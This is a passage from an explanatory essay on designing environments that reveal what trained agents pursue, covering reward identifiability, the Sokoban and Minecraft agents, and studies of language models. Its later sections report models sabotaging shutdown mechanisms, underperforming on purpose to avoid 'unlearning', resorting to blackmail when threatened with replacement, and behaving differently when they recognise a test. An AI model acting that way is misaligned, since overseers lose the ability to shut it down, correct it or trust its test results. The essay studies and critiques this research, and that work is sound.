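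Scaling only the kernels of the path channels didn't work as well as scaling all the recurrent kernels. If the path channels alone extended plans, the two should have worked about equally well. The other channels may contribute more than the account implies, which would also fit the 10.5% drop when the team erased them.

### What the agent values

The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to another and then comes back to the first, which saves walking. The team still doesn't know how the network decides when to switch boxes.

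They make the bolder claim that the agent is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning, and that its learned value differs from its training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the activations that determine which plan the agent chooses don't include this penalty. The agent favours short paths only because they connect sooner.

The longer-path test supports the claim about the charge, with the reservations already given. It is more debatable whether the activations amount to a value. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that the network estimates a value for each competing plan and picks the best, and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't search in that sense. The 2025 paper treats a plan's strength as something like its value, because the strongest plan wins. By that definition the agent does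 have a learned value, but saying that it "values connecting quickly" adds little to the description of how the kernels work.

The network does have information about length, because its separate estimate of future reward probably works by counting the squares in the plan and so should fall as the plan gets longer. But that estimate doesn't choose the route. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's estimate peaked at a wall, but its policy ran straight through it. In ordinary Sokoban levels, where all plans start together, the agent loses very little reward by choosing the first plan to connect, so training put little pressure on the network to compare lengths instead.

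## Which environments would reveal a goal, and can they be found by search?

The Sokoban researchers designed their two-route level by hand, using a detailed account of how the network's plans grow. Without such an account, it is harder to know what environment to build. Theorists have worked out how many environments an observer needs to infer what somebody wants, and other researchers have written programs that search for revealing environments. Both help, but the theory describes an agent quite unlike a trained network with fixed weights.

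### Many rewards fit one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward behind an agent's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given reward. A psychologist faces a similar problem when watching a mouse in a maze and trying to work out what motivates it.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a small walled grid. From every square, the agent takes a shortest path to a square x and stays there. Only x may be rewarding, or another square, y, may be a little rewarding too, with the agent passing through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Both rewards produce the same policy in this maze, so watching the agent there for longer won't show which is correct.

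Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four squares lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. But adding a constant is harmless only if runs never end. In a maze where touching the cross ends the episode, an extra point per step would reward the agent for delaying. A reward of zero everywhere is harder to deal with because it makes every policy equally good, so no experiment can rule out an indifferent agent that happens to walk to x.

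Reward shaping, which adds extra rewards in training to guide an agent, creates another kind of ambiguity. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a bicycle with four positions in a row before a goal. Each move loses 1 point, except that the move into the goal earns 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every move forward. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still loses 1, so the bicycle can go back and forth for ever, gaining 1 point each round trip, without reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated bicycle similarly rode in circles because its designers had rewarded it for heading towards the goal but not penalised it for heading away.

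Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which extra rewards are safe. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The best policies then stay the same. If the bicycle's four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and there is no discounting, a move forward adds 3 and a move back subtracts 3, so going back and forth gains nothing. The bonuses along any route from one place to another add up to the difference between the two potentials. All the routes get the same bonus, so the best one is still the best.

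The interpretations "it wants to reach the goal" and "it wants to reach the goal, enjoys every step towards it and equally dislikes every step away" may therefore predict the same behaviour in every environment, in which case no maze can separate them. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward except rescaling can alter the best policy in some environment.

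### What more environments add

In the example by Amin and Singh, a second maze shows that y is rewarding, and a third shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. This gives a rough idea of how rewarding y is relative to x. If the agent's discount factor were 0.8, preferring y at 4 steps to x at 11 would mean that $0.8^4 R(y) \ge 0.8^{11} R(x)$, so the reward for y would be at least $0.8^7$, or about 21%, of the reward for x.

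They prove that an experimenter with unlimited power over the environment can measure the whole reward this way. The proof assumes a fixed set of $d$ states, a reward that depends only on the state, and an agent that acts optimally in every environment. The experimenter sees what the agent would do in every state and can make any action lead anywhere.

The experimenter pairs up the states. In each state, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the paired state, so the agent's choice shows which of the two it prefers. One environment can test all the pairs at once, and the winners are paired again, as in a knockout tournament, until only the best state is left. A second tournament finds the worst state. Then, in each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. By adjusting the odds until the agent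 is indifferent, the experimenter learns where that state lies between the best and the worst in the agent's preferences.

The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of $d/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error. For a grid of 64 squares, the two tournaments take 6 environments each. Seven rounds of gambles then bring the error below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, for a total of 19 environments. The scale and the constant remain unknown, as does whether the agent is simply indifferent.

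Real experimenters can't make actions lead anywhere they like, so Amin and Singh also tried a version where they could only add and remove walls. In a 10-by-10 grid, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. A greedy algorithm chose each maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible. After 25 mazes, the largest error in its estimate of any square's reward averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of picking mazes at random. The best method that used a single maze had an error above 5.

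Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that just two environments can be enough, for an agent that reveals more about itself. They assume that the agent trades reward against a bonus for acting unpredictably, with a known weight $\lambda$. Such an agent takes every action sometimes, and takes better ones more often, so its probabilities show how much better they are. Even so, one environment is not enough. For any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the reward

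$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

makes the observed policy $\pi$ optimal. Here $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. In a maze with 64 squares and four moves, the reward consists of 256 numbers, but the policy supplies only 192 independent ones. The other 64 are the values of $v$, which the observer can choose freely.

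Suppose the observer also sees the best policy for the same reward under a different discount factor, or with actions that lead to different places. Requiring the reward to fit both policies gives 256 equations for the 128 unknown values of $v$ in the two environments. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of shaping. The method fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new reward.

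The theorems are consistent with the shaping result, by which some rewards are indistinguishable in every environment, because they restrict what the reward may depend on. Cao and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, whereas a shaping bonus also depends on the state the agent reaches next. If the experimenter changes where an action leads, a fixed reward for that action no longer works as a shaping bonus, and the agent's behaviour can reveal it. Cao and colleagues also warn that for some pairs of environments, small errors in estimating the policy cause large errors in the inferred reward.

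### Choosing the next maze

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments one at a time. Their program keeps a probability for each candidate reward $R$, and picks the environment $T$ that solves

$$\max_T \min_\pi \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_{R,T} - V^\pi_{R,T}\right]$$

where $V^*_{R,T}$ is the best possible score under $R$ and $V^\pi_{R,T}$ is the score of policy $\pi$. The program finds the policy that would lose least on average, given what it knows, and then the environment where even that policy loses most.

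For the maze agent, suppose that the cross and the corner are equally likely goals, that reaching the right one is worth 1, and that there is only time to reach one. If they are far apart, any policy picks the wrong one half the time and loses 0.5 on average. If the cross is in the corner, the loss is 0. It is also 0 if walls block the way to both, because no policy could reach either goal. The formula therefore selects the maze where the cross is far from the corner and both can be reached.

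In a maze experiment, an expert walked to the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding lava. The program could move obstacles but not the goals or the lava, and was given two of the expert's walks in each maze. After three mazes, it had located all three goals and most of the lava. Repeating one maze revealed only the nearest goal. Placing obstacles at random also failed to reveal all the goals, partly because some of the resulting mazes were unsolvable.

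They then tested a related method on a maze with continuous movement and on three simulated bodies (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Swimmer) whose physics they varied. Each method watched 50 demonstrations and inferred a reward, and the researchers trained a new policy on that reward in environments the method hadn't seen. A score of 100 means expert performance and 0 means random play:

| Task | One environment | Several, chosen at random | Several, chosen by the program |
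|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 52 | 53 | 71 |
| Hopper | 34 | 56 | 52 |
| HalfCheetah | 16 | 40 | 35 |
| Swimmer | 44 | 53 | 69 |

In all four tasks, choosing environments carefully beat using a single environment. It beat random choice in two of them, and the differences in the other two were within the margin of error. When environments take little compute to run, as they usually do for a simulated agent, random variation may be good enough.

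### A fixed network can't adapt

All these methods assume that the agent acts optimally, or nearly so, in each new environment. This is reasonable for a person who knows the rules, but not for a network that has finished training. In the tournament described above, "left" might keep the agent where it is and "right" might make it jump across the grid. The picture a maze network receives doesn't show that the rules have changed. If the network chooses "left" because left used to lead to the cross, someone using the method would conclude that it prefers the square it is standing on.

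New walls are less of a problem because the agent can see them, but a network may still get lost among them. The agent that had always found its reward in the south of a room collected it only 23% of the time in the north. A researcher using a method that assumes competence would conclude that the agent cares little for rewards in the north, when it may just be bad at getting there. Kleine Buening and colleagues allow for some mistakes by assuming that the expert tends to choose better actions but does not always do so. This assumption accounts for occasional mistakes, but not for a network that fails in the same way every time.

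The definition of an agent in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) helps show what has gone wrong. Under this definition, a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It reaches the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenters moved the cheese so that it was usually on the left, and the mouse knew this, it would go left.

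A thermostat isn't an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't adapt if somebody swapped its heater for a cooler. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the swap. Kenton and colleagues similarly say that the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent, but the fixed policy it produces generally isn't.

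They distinguish changes made before a policy is chosen, to which it can adapt, from changes made afterwards, to which it can't. The theorems about inferring rewards need the first kind, since the agent has to find the best policy for each new environment. The tests in the earlier sections use the second kind. Confusing the two can lead to a wrong conclusion about an agent. Suppose an agent trained with the cross always in the corner now ignores the cross and walks to the corner. If a researcher retrained it with the cross elsewhere, it would probably learn to go to the cross. That would show what the training process produces, but the original network would still walk to the corner.

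*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the definition because whether something counts as an agent can depend on how somebody draws the causal model. One version of the mouse example contains an agent and another doesn't, although they describe essentially the same situation. The paper also calls the method theoretical and proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness instead of a yes-or-no answer. The dispute matters little for claims such as "this network goes to the corner", which are about behaviour and can be true whether or not the network counts as an agent.

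### Searching for strange behaviour

Another approach is to look for situations where a fixed network behaves unexpectedly. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) start with a trained agent, 10,000 frames of its play and a target, such as that the agent predicts a very low score. They train a second network to compress each frame into a short list of numbers and redraw the frame from that list. They then adjust the numbers until the agent's response to the redrawn frame meets the target.

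The redrawn frames have to keep what the agent relies on. An ordinary compression network tends to lose Pong's tiny ball, so the researchers gave more weight to pixels that affect the agent's output. Their Pong agent scored 14 on both the real frames and the frames redrawn with their method, but −8 on frames redrawn with the ordinary method. In Q*bert, however, the score fell from 64 on real frames to 31 on frames redrawn with their method, so the redrawn frames don't always keep everything that matters.

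In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that has to surface for air. The researchers generated images in which the agent rated a chosen action highly. Whichever action they chose, many of the images showed the oxygen nearly gone, a situation in which only going up makes sense. They suspected that the agent hadn't learned to surface, then watched it play and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

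They also trained a driving agent in a simulator where pedestrians crossed only when it was safe. The pictures in which this agent expected a low score contained cars and traffic lights, but none showed the car about to hit a person, so the researchers suspected that the agent didn't recognise the danger to pedestrians. They built an environment where people crossed while looking at their phones, and the agent ran them over.

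This is a real prediction tested on an unmodified agent, though not a very risky one. The researchers designed the training environment, and anyone who knew that its pedestrians never stepped in front of a car might have predicted the same thing without generating any pictures. They don't report how often the agent hit someone. An agent that sees the danger but brakes too late would also run people over, so the test would need to record when it brakes.

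A generated picture may show a situation that could never arise. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, avoid this by reaching unusual situations through actions in the environment. They run a trained agent in its training environment and pause it at a random moment. A separate exploration policy then takes over for a fixed number of steps, and the original agent continues from there.

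The researchers tested whether watching such runs helps people predict the agent. Online participants watched ten videos of an agent in a small grid of rooms, then answered questions about what it would do when it started in a different room. Some saw ordinary runs, some saw runs containing moments when the agent strongly preferred one action, and some saw runs that continued from the unusual places. One task was to pick the agent's real continuation out of three, and the other was to say whether it would reach its goal. The new method beat the other two on only one of the tasks, even though the researchers had programmed an ideal exploration policy by hand. The method also can't show how the agent behaves in places that are unreachable in training or after a general change to the rules. If the agent has a memory, the detour itself might affect what it does next.

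### Is the agent or the environment at fault?

A search over many environments will turn up failures, and some will occur because the task is impossible. Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025) check for impossible tasks with a program called AIProbe, described in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*. It takes a simulator, an agent that it can run but not inspect, and a list of features that may vary, such as the size of a grid (from 3 to 50 squares a side) and the number of lava tiles.

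To get 100 environments, AIProbe divides the range of each feature into 100 equal parts and draws one value from each, which covers the ranges more evenly than ordinary random sampling. It then generates start and goal positions. For each task, a planner that does not use the agent's policy searches for a safe sequence of actions that reaches the goal. When the agent fails, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent if the planner found a solution and to the environment if it did not. Mehta and colleagues report that AIProbe found more errors, and more distinct ones, than earlier methods in five domains.

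A planner can check with little computation whether a test maze is solvable, and this is usually quicker than training a new agent in it. The planner searches only to a limited depth, so it can miss a long solution. If an agent fails in a solvable maze, the check also doesn't show whether the agent got lost or was pursuing something else.

Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, use a search to explain why an agent didn't do what an observer expected. In their example, the observer expects a taxi to drive straight to a passenger, but it goes somewhere else first. The program is given a model of the environment, the expected behaviour and a list of possible changes to the rules. It tries the changes, alone and in combination, to find the smallest set that produces the expected behaviour. Letting the taxi drive through walls makes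 no difference. When the taxi no longer needs fuel, it drives straight to the passenger, so the explanation is that the observer didn't know it needed fuel.

The researchers tried this in 12 environments, making up to three changes at a time. In its worst single-agent environment, the fastest version of the search still scored 84% on a measure of how well the new behaviour matched what the observer expected.

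But the program retrains the taxi after every change. In the terms of Kenton and colleagues, it studies the training process, so the explanation may not hold for the original network. That network might send the taxi to the filling station even when the tank is full. The researcher can test this without retraining by starting the original taxi with plenty of fuel and checking whether it still makes the detour.

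### From a surprise to a test

A search can find behaviour that nobody would have thought to look for, but it doesn't explain that behaviour. It also selects for flukes. Suppose an agent goes to the cross, but wanders off by accident in 0.4% of runs. A search through 1,000 mazes will find about four where it went elsewhere. If all four happen to have a long wall on the left, a researcher might conclude that the agent follows walls on the left. Those four mazes can't be evidence for this, because the idea came from them.

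Running the same mazes again with new random seeds will remove most of the accidents. It won't remove mistakes that the network makes every time in one particular maze, so the researcher also needs new mazes with a long wall on the left. The prediction for these should be specific enough that the results could contradict it. As a precaution, the researcher can search only half of the generated mazes and set the other half aside until the prediction is written down.

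A researcher who already has two rival accounts can avoid this problem by writing each one as a small program, one that walks to the cross and one that walks to the corner. A computer then searches thousands of mazes for those where the two programs take the most different paths, and a planner checks that both destinations are reachable. The real agent runs only after the researcher has chosen the mazes and recorded both predictions, so its lucky and unlucky runs can't influence the choice.

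This search can only distinguish between accounts that someone has already written down. The researcher still needs to run the agent in a wide range of environments to find behaviour that neither account predicts, then write a new account and test it in mazes the agent hasn't seen.

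## Does the method work on larger agents, including language models?

Researchers have built environments that reveal how agents far larger than the maze and Sokoban networks behave. But they have usually based these environments on general knowledge, on watching the agent or on reading its written reasoning, and seldom on studying its internals.

### A villager in place of a tree trunk

*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos et al., 2024) studied VPT, an agent with 250 million parameters that plays Minecraft from the screen image. Its developers first trained it to imitate people in 70,000 hours of video, then used reinforcement learning for more than 230,000 hours of game time to make it better at obtaining a diamond pickaxe. VPT begins an episode by walking to the nearest tree and chopping four logs. It gets the pickaxe about 2% of the time.

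Part of VPT's network is a transformer, whose attention heads set how much weight each earlier input gets. VPT has 64 heads, and each can draw on the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. Most of the weight went to the last three or four frames and to a few key moments, such as the message that appears after making a stone pickaxe. One head switched to the current frame whenever the agent looked up to chop the logs above it. These weights apply to whole frames, so they can't show which part of a frame makes VPT treat something as a tree. Saliency maps are a little more useful here, and suggested that the leaves matter more than the trunk from a distance.

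Ablation didn't explain how VPT recognises trees either. The team set each of 8,192 attention outputs to zero, one at a time, in every frame of a 15-second recording. The agent's actions changed noticeably only when no action was already very likely. With a tree straight ahead, the probability of attacking is often above 99.99%, and removing a single output doesn't noticeably change a probability that high.

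The idea for the villager scene came from vision networks, which often recognise an object by things that merely tend to appear with it. The team first looked for villagers standing under leaves in ordinary Minecraft villages. VPT sometimes attacked them, but they ran away and it stopped attacking. The team then fixed a villager in brown clothes in place with four invisible blocks and put leaves and logs above it. In roughly 30% of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, which takes about 20 punches.

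Jucys and colleagues conclude that VPT mistakes the villager for a tree trunk, which they call goal misgeneralisation. That may be right, but there were real logs above the villager, so VPT may have been trying to reach those while the villager was in the way. In one recorded episode, it punched the villager for a few seconds and then looked up to chop the logs. The paper doesn't report three control scenes that would help: the same leaves and logs with nobody underneath, a villager without leaves, and a villager in another colour. In a preliminary experiment, the team let VPT attack only when its probability of attacking was at least 99%. It still chopped a real tree but left the villager alone, so the network may distinguish between the two to some extent.

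Nobody has shown the same behaviour in an independent agent. The team briefly tried STEVE-1, which follows written instructions. When told to "chop trees", it spent several minutes destroying a village house. But STEVE-1 is built on VPT, so it isn't independent, and the instruction itself may explain the behaviour, since Minecraft houses often contain logs.

Another of the team's experiments shows why a single run of such an agent is weak evidence. They gave VPT enough logs at the start to make a crafting table. On the first try, it dropped them and went to chop trees, which could suggest that it cares more about chopping than about wood. It took over 500 more episodes to see this again, or about 125 hours of processor time at about 15 minutes per episode.

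Later work on robots has tended to either interpret the network or modify the environment, but not both. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found groups of neurons in robot-control networks that correspond to words such as "fast" and "slow". To test this, they activated the groups in simulation, and the "fast" ones moved the robot's hand about 28% further on average than the "slow" ones. *EnvTrap* (2026) changes the scene, pairing a safe version with one where the same action causes harm. Three robot policies took the same action in 84% to 90% of pairs and triggered the hazard in 80% to 93% of the harmful versions. This is good evidence that the policies ignore consequences, but it didn't come from inspecting their networks.

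### When the environment is text

A language-model agent reads and writes text and uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser. Developers first train its network to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, then train it further, partly with reinforcement learning that rewards completed tasks. Its environment consists of instructions, files and responses from tools, so a researcher changes it by editing them.

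Such edits are easy to make but hard to interpret. An instruction is part of what the agent observes and also sets its goal, whereas moving the cheese in a maze doesn't tell the agent to want something else. One new sentence can change what the agent should pursue, how much seems to be at stake and how much the scene looks like a test, all at once, so fat-hand changes are hard to avoid. The training text is also so broad that nobody can list which things always occurred together in it.

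A gridworld avoids some of these problems. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, on grids written as text. The agent always fetched a key when it needed one to open a door. When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short paths, it collected a useless key lying on one of them in 67.3% of runs. This may be partly because the agent preferred that side of the grid. The researchers also ran the same grids without the key, but they report how much the routes overlapped, not how often the agent took the path where the key had been.

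### Self-preservation or unclear instructions?

The clearest example of using task edits to distinguish between rival explanations concerns shutdown. Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish maths problems. One explanation is that the models value their own survival, and another is that their instructions conflicted and it was unclear which took priority.

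In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tested these explanations in a similar environment, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to run a command to get each new problem, and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that the next use of the command would shut the machine down, so the model could never submit its answers if it obeyed.

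They counted a run as compliant only if the model used the command immediately. Submitting early or looking at a file first counted as non-compliance, so the rates below do not measure sabotage. Each rate comes from 1,000 runs.

| Version of the task | If the model wants to survive | If its instructions are unclear | Gemini complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Resists | Resists | 7% |
| Advance warning that it must allow shutdown | Resists | Resists less | 84% |
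| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else | Still resists sometimes | Complies | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | Resists more | Complies | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | Resists | Complies | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, in 500 runs each. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 runs of each of these versions, so its true rate of non-compliance in each is unlikely to be above about 0.3%.

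The last row is the most informative. In the two rows above it, a strong command might have outweighed a weak drive to survive. For the last row, the team restored the original wording and removed only the conflict with the maths task, and the resistance still disappeared.

This experiment tests an explanation based on the model's behaviour and reasoning text, not its network internals. The Google DeepMind team read what Gemini wrote after the shutdown notice. In the version with an advance warning, whenever Gemini failed to comply, it had written that it needed to finish its task or at least save its progress. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, also recommends reading the reasoning for hypotheses and then testing them by changing the environment. The second step is essential because reasoning text doesn't always accurately reflect what drives a model.

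### What the replies dispute

Palisade's researchers partly agree. One of them replied that they had never claimed the models had a survival drive, and that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks. The two groups disagree about how well clear instructions work. In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, Palisade told models that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction", and OpenAI's reasoning models often resisted anyway. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's prompts in their environment and also found them less effective than their own. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. It reports that models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing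 instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* made the more basic objection that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, because an agent that is off can't achieve it. On this view, the models did treat avoiding shutdown as useful, but gave priority to explicit instructions. Someone on the team's side replied that avoiding shutdown to finish a particular task is different from seeking survival in general, and that the first was enough to explain the results.

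I think the reply is right about what the experiment tested, but the commenter's account also predicts every row of the table.

 

A model that avoids shutdown only to complete its task has no reason to resist once its instructions are clear or the task is finished. The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts but differ on how worrying they are. The team's side thinks a goal that clear instructions can override is fairly manageable. The commenter expects such instructions to fail as models get better at long tasks, because nobody can write one for every harmful action that might help with a task.

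Another commenter pointed to a test by the AI company Anthropic in which removing the conflict did not stop most models from resorting to blackmail. The models had no explicit goal, and the only threat was replacement by a model with the same goals. Anthropic couldn't say how much of the blackmail came from a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning or suspicion of the set-up. So although the shutdown result is good evidence about one environment, it is only weak evidence about self-preservation elsewhere.

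### Edits that change more than one thing

Google DeepMind's clearer instruction gave shutdown precedence and also told Gemini to keep using the command, because Gemini had sometimes done nothing as a way of accepting shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may come from correcting that misunderstanding.

To test for deliberate underperformance, Gerson and Aditya, in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, gave models an arithmetic test and a file stating that any model scoring above 50% would undergo "unlearning" instead of deployment. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. This could be self-preservation, but the model's reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted a low score. After edits meant to correct that impression, the rate fell to 4.2%, and o3's fell from 31.6% to 0%.

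The edits removed a sentence about deployment, lengthened the file and moved the consequences into a change log, with a note that models wouldn't see them during evaluation. Any of these changes might also have made the threat less noticeable or less believable, so the researchers' conclusion that confusion fully explained the low scores is too strong. They have since said they are less sure about o3, whose full reasoning they couldn't read. Testing each change separately would help isolate its effect.

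Making changes one at a time can also mislead, if several motives lead to the same action. In the companion post *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. The company's files revealed that its main client used the product to watch an ethnic minority. Kimi disclosed this in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate to 35%, and it fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several concerns together. Similarly, ablating one part of a network can have little effect when other parts do the same job.

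Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) took a more systematic approach in *Propensity Inference*. They varied 12 features of the task independently in 11 environments and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. They used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed the odds of misbehaviour. Strategic features, such as a threat to replace the model, predicted misbehaviour about as well as non-strategic ones, such as instructions on how to reason.

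They also warn that a researcher who rewrites a threatening scenario until the model misbehaves may have found only a fluke. Removing the threat would then probably reduce the misbehaviour, but so would almost any other change. To limit this risk, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their revisions on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

### Starting from the network's internals

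*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to the method of the earlier sections. It examined a web agent that sometimes chose page elements that didn't exist. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to pick from a list of available actions at each step, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions on live websites were not on the list.

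A simple classifier could partly predict these errors from the network's activations before the agent had written anything. Its AUC was 0.80, so it ranked a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen valid action 80% of the time (guessing gives 50%). Pushing the activations away from the pattern that predicted errors corrected 85.4% of the errors but turned 7% of the valid actions into errors. In intermediate layers, the network often settled on a generic action such as "Search" or "Find", whether or not the page offered one, which may explain the errors.

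Aghzal and colleagues made two changes to the agent's input, but neither tests that account. First, they removed the valid action the agent had chosen and reran the agent, which made up an action in only 38% of cases. They did this to get matched pairs of runs for swapping activations, and had no rival accounts that predicted different rates. The agent also chose the same action at the next step in only 28.1% of pairs. Second, they reformatted the list of actions. The same steering then corrected 58.1% of errors instead of 85.4%, so the direction they had found partly reflected the format. This is a useful check on the steering, but it still tests an edited network.

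A proper test would add a working search box to pages that lack one but where the intermediate layers favour "Search". If the agent commits to a generic plan without checking it against the page, it should choose the new box and make fewer errors. If it instead copies badly from long lists, the search box should help no more than any other added element.

Other 2026 work on language-model agents also edits the agents' internals but not their environments. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) finds activations associated with success in simulated household tasks and steers the agent with them. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) removes a signal and reruns the interaction, since one altered action changes what follows. No experiment has yet derived a written prediction from a language-model agent's activations, one that a reader of its reasoning text wouldn't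 have made, and tested it in a new task.

### When the agent recognises a test

A new maze may be unfamiliar to a maze agent, but the agent has no concept of an experiment. A language model's training data includes text about AI safety tests, and if the model recognises that it is in one, it may behave better than usual or treat the situation as a game. The experiment then measures how the model acts when it suspects a test.

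In the shutdown study, most of Gemini's non-compliant runs after an advance warning were ones in which it wondered whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. This suspicion appeared in 89% of those runs, compared with 33% in the original version without the warning. Non-compliant runs fell from 930 to 160 with the warning, but those with the suspicion fell only from about 310 to 140, while those without it fell from about 620 to about 18. The suspicion also makes the version that threatened replacement a weaker test, because a model that doesn't believe the threat has no reason to resist it.

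Current models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from evaluations and from real use. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best. A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, but some do. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of cases where the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

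Searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested will miss some cases. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in every model it covers, a simple classifier could detect from activations whether the model was under evaluation, with a best AUC above 0.7. The models' internal representations did not always match what they wrote. This internal signal can also affect behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), steering a Llama model along a direction that separates tests from real use changed its results on three other tasks, while steering along random directions of matched size did not.

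Researchers have several partial remedies, the simplest of which is to make the scene realistic. Gerson and Aditya ask whether a reasonable person would believe the scene could happen. They criticize one of their own environments, a guessing game whose code revealed where the answer was, because a model could easily take it for a hacking puzzle.

A second check compares runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. In the investor email study, disclosure rates were nearly identical in both groups. Aditya and Gerson infer that the model noticed the setting was artificial but didn't change its behaviour to suit the test. That is reassuring, though a model may also suspect a test without mentioning it.

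Matched edits are probably the most useful control. If both versions of a task look equally like a test, a difference in behaviour between them is harder to attribute to the model suspecting a test. A researcher can check this by mixing transcripts of each version with transcripts of real use and asking a model to pick out the tests. The real transcripts should come from the same family of models, because Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. If the version with a threat is easier to identify as a test than the version without, the comparison is confounded.

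Even when the two versions are perfectly matched, a model that is sure it is being tested may behave well in both, hiding a difference that would appear in real use. The researcher can therefore run both versions in a plainly artificial setting and in a realistic one. If the threat changes behaviour only in the realistic setting, suspicion of being tested probably masked its effect in the artificial one. Steering the model away from recognising tests can provide further evidence, but the result then applies to an edited network.
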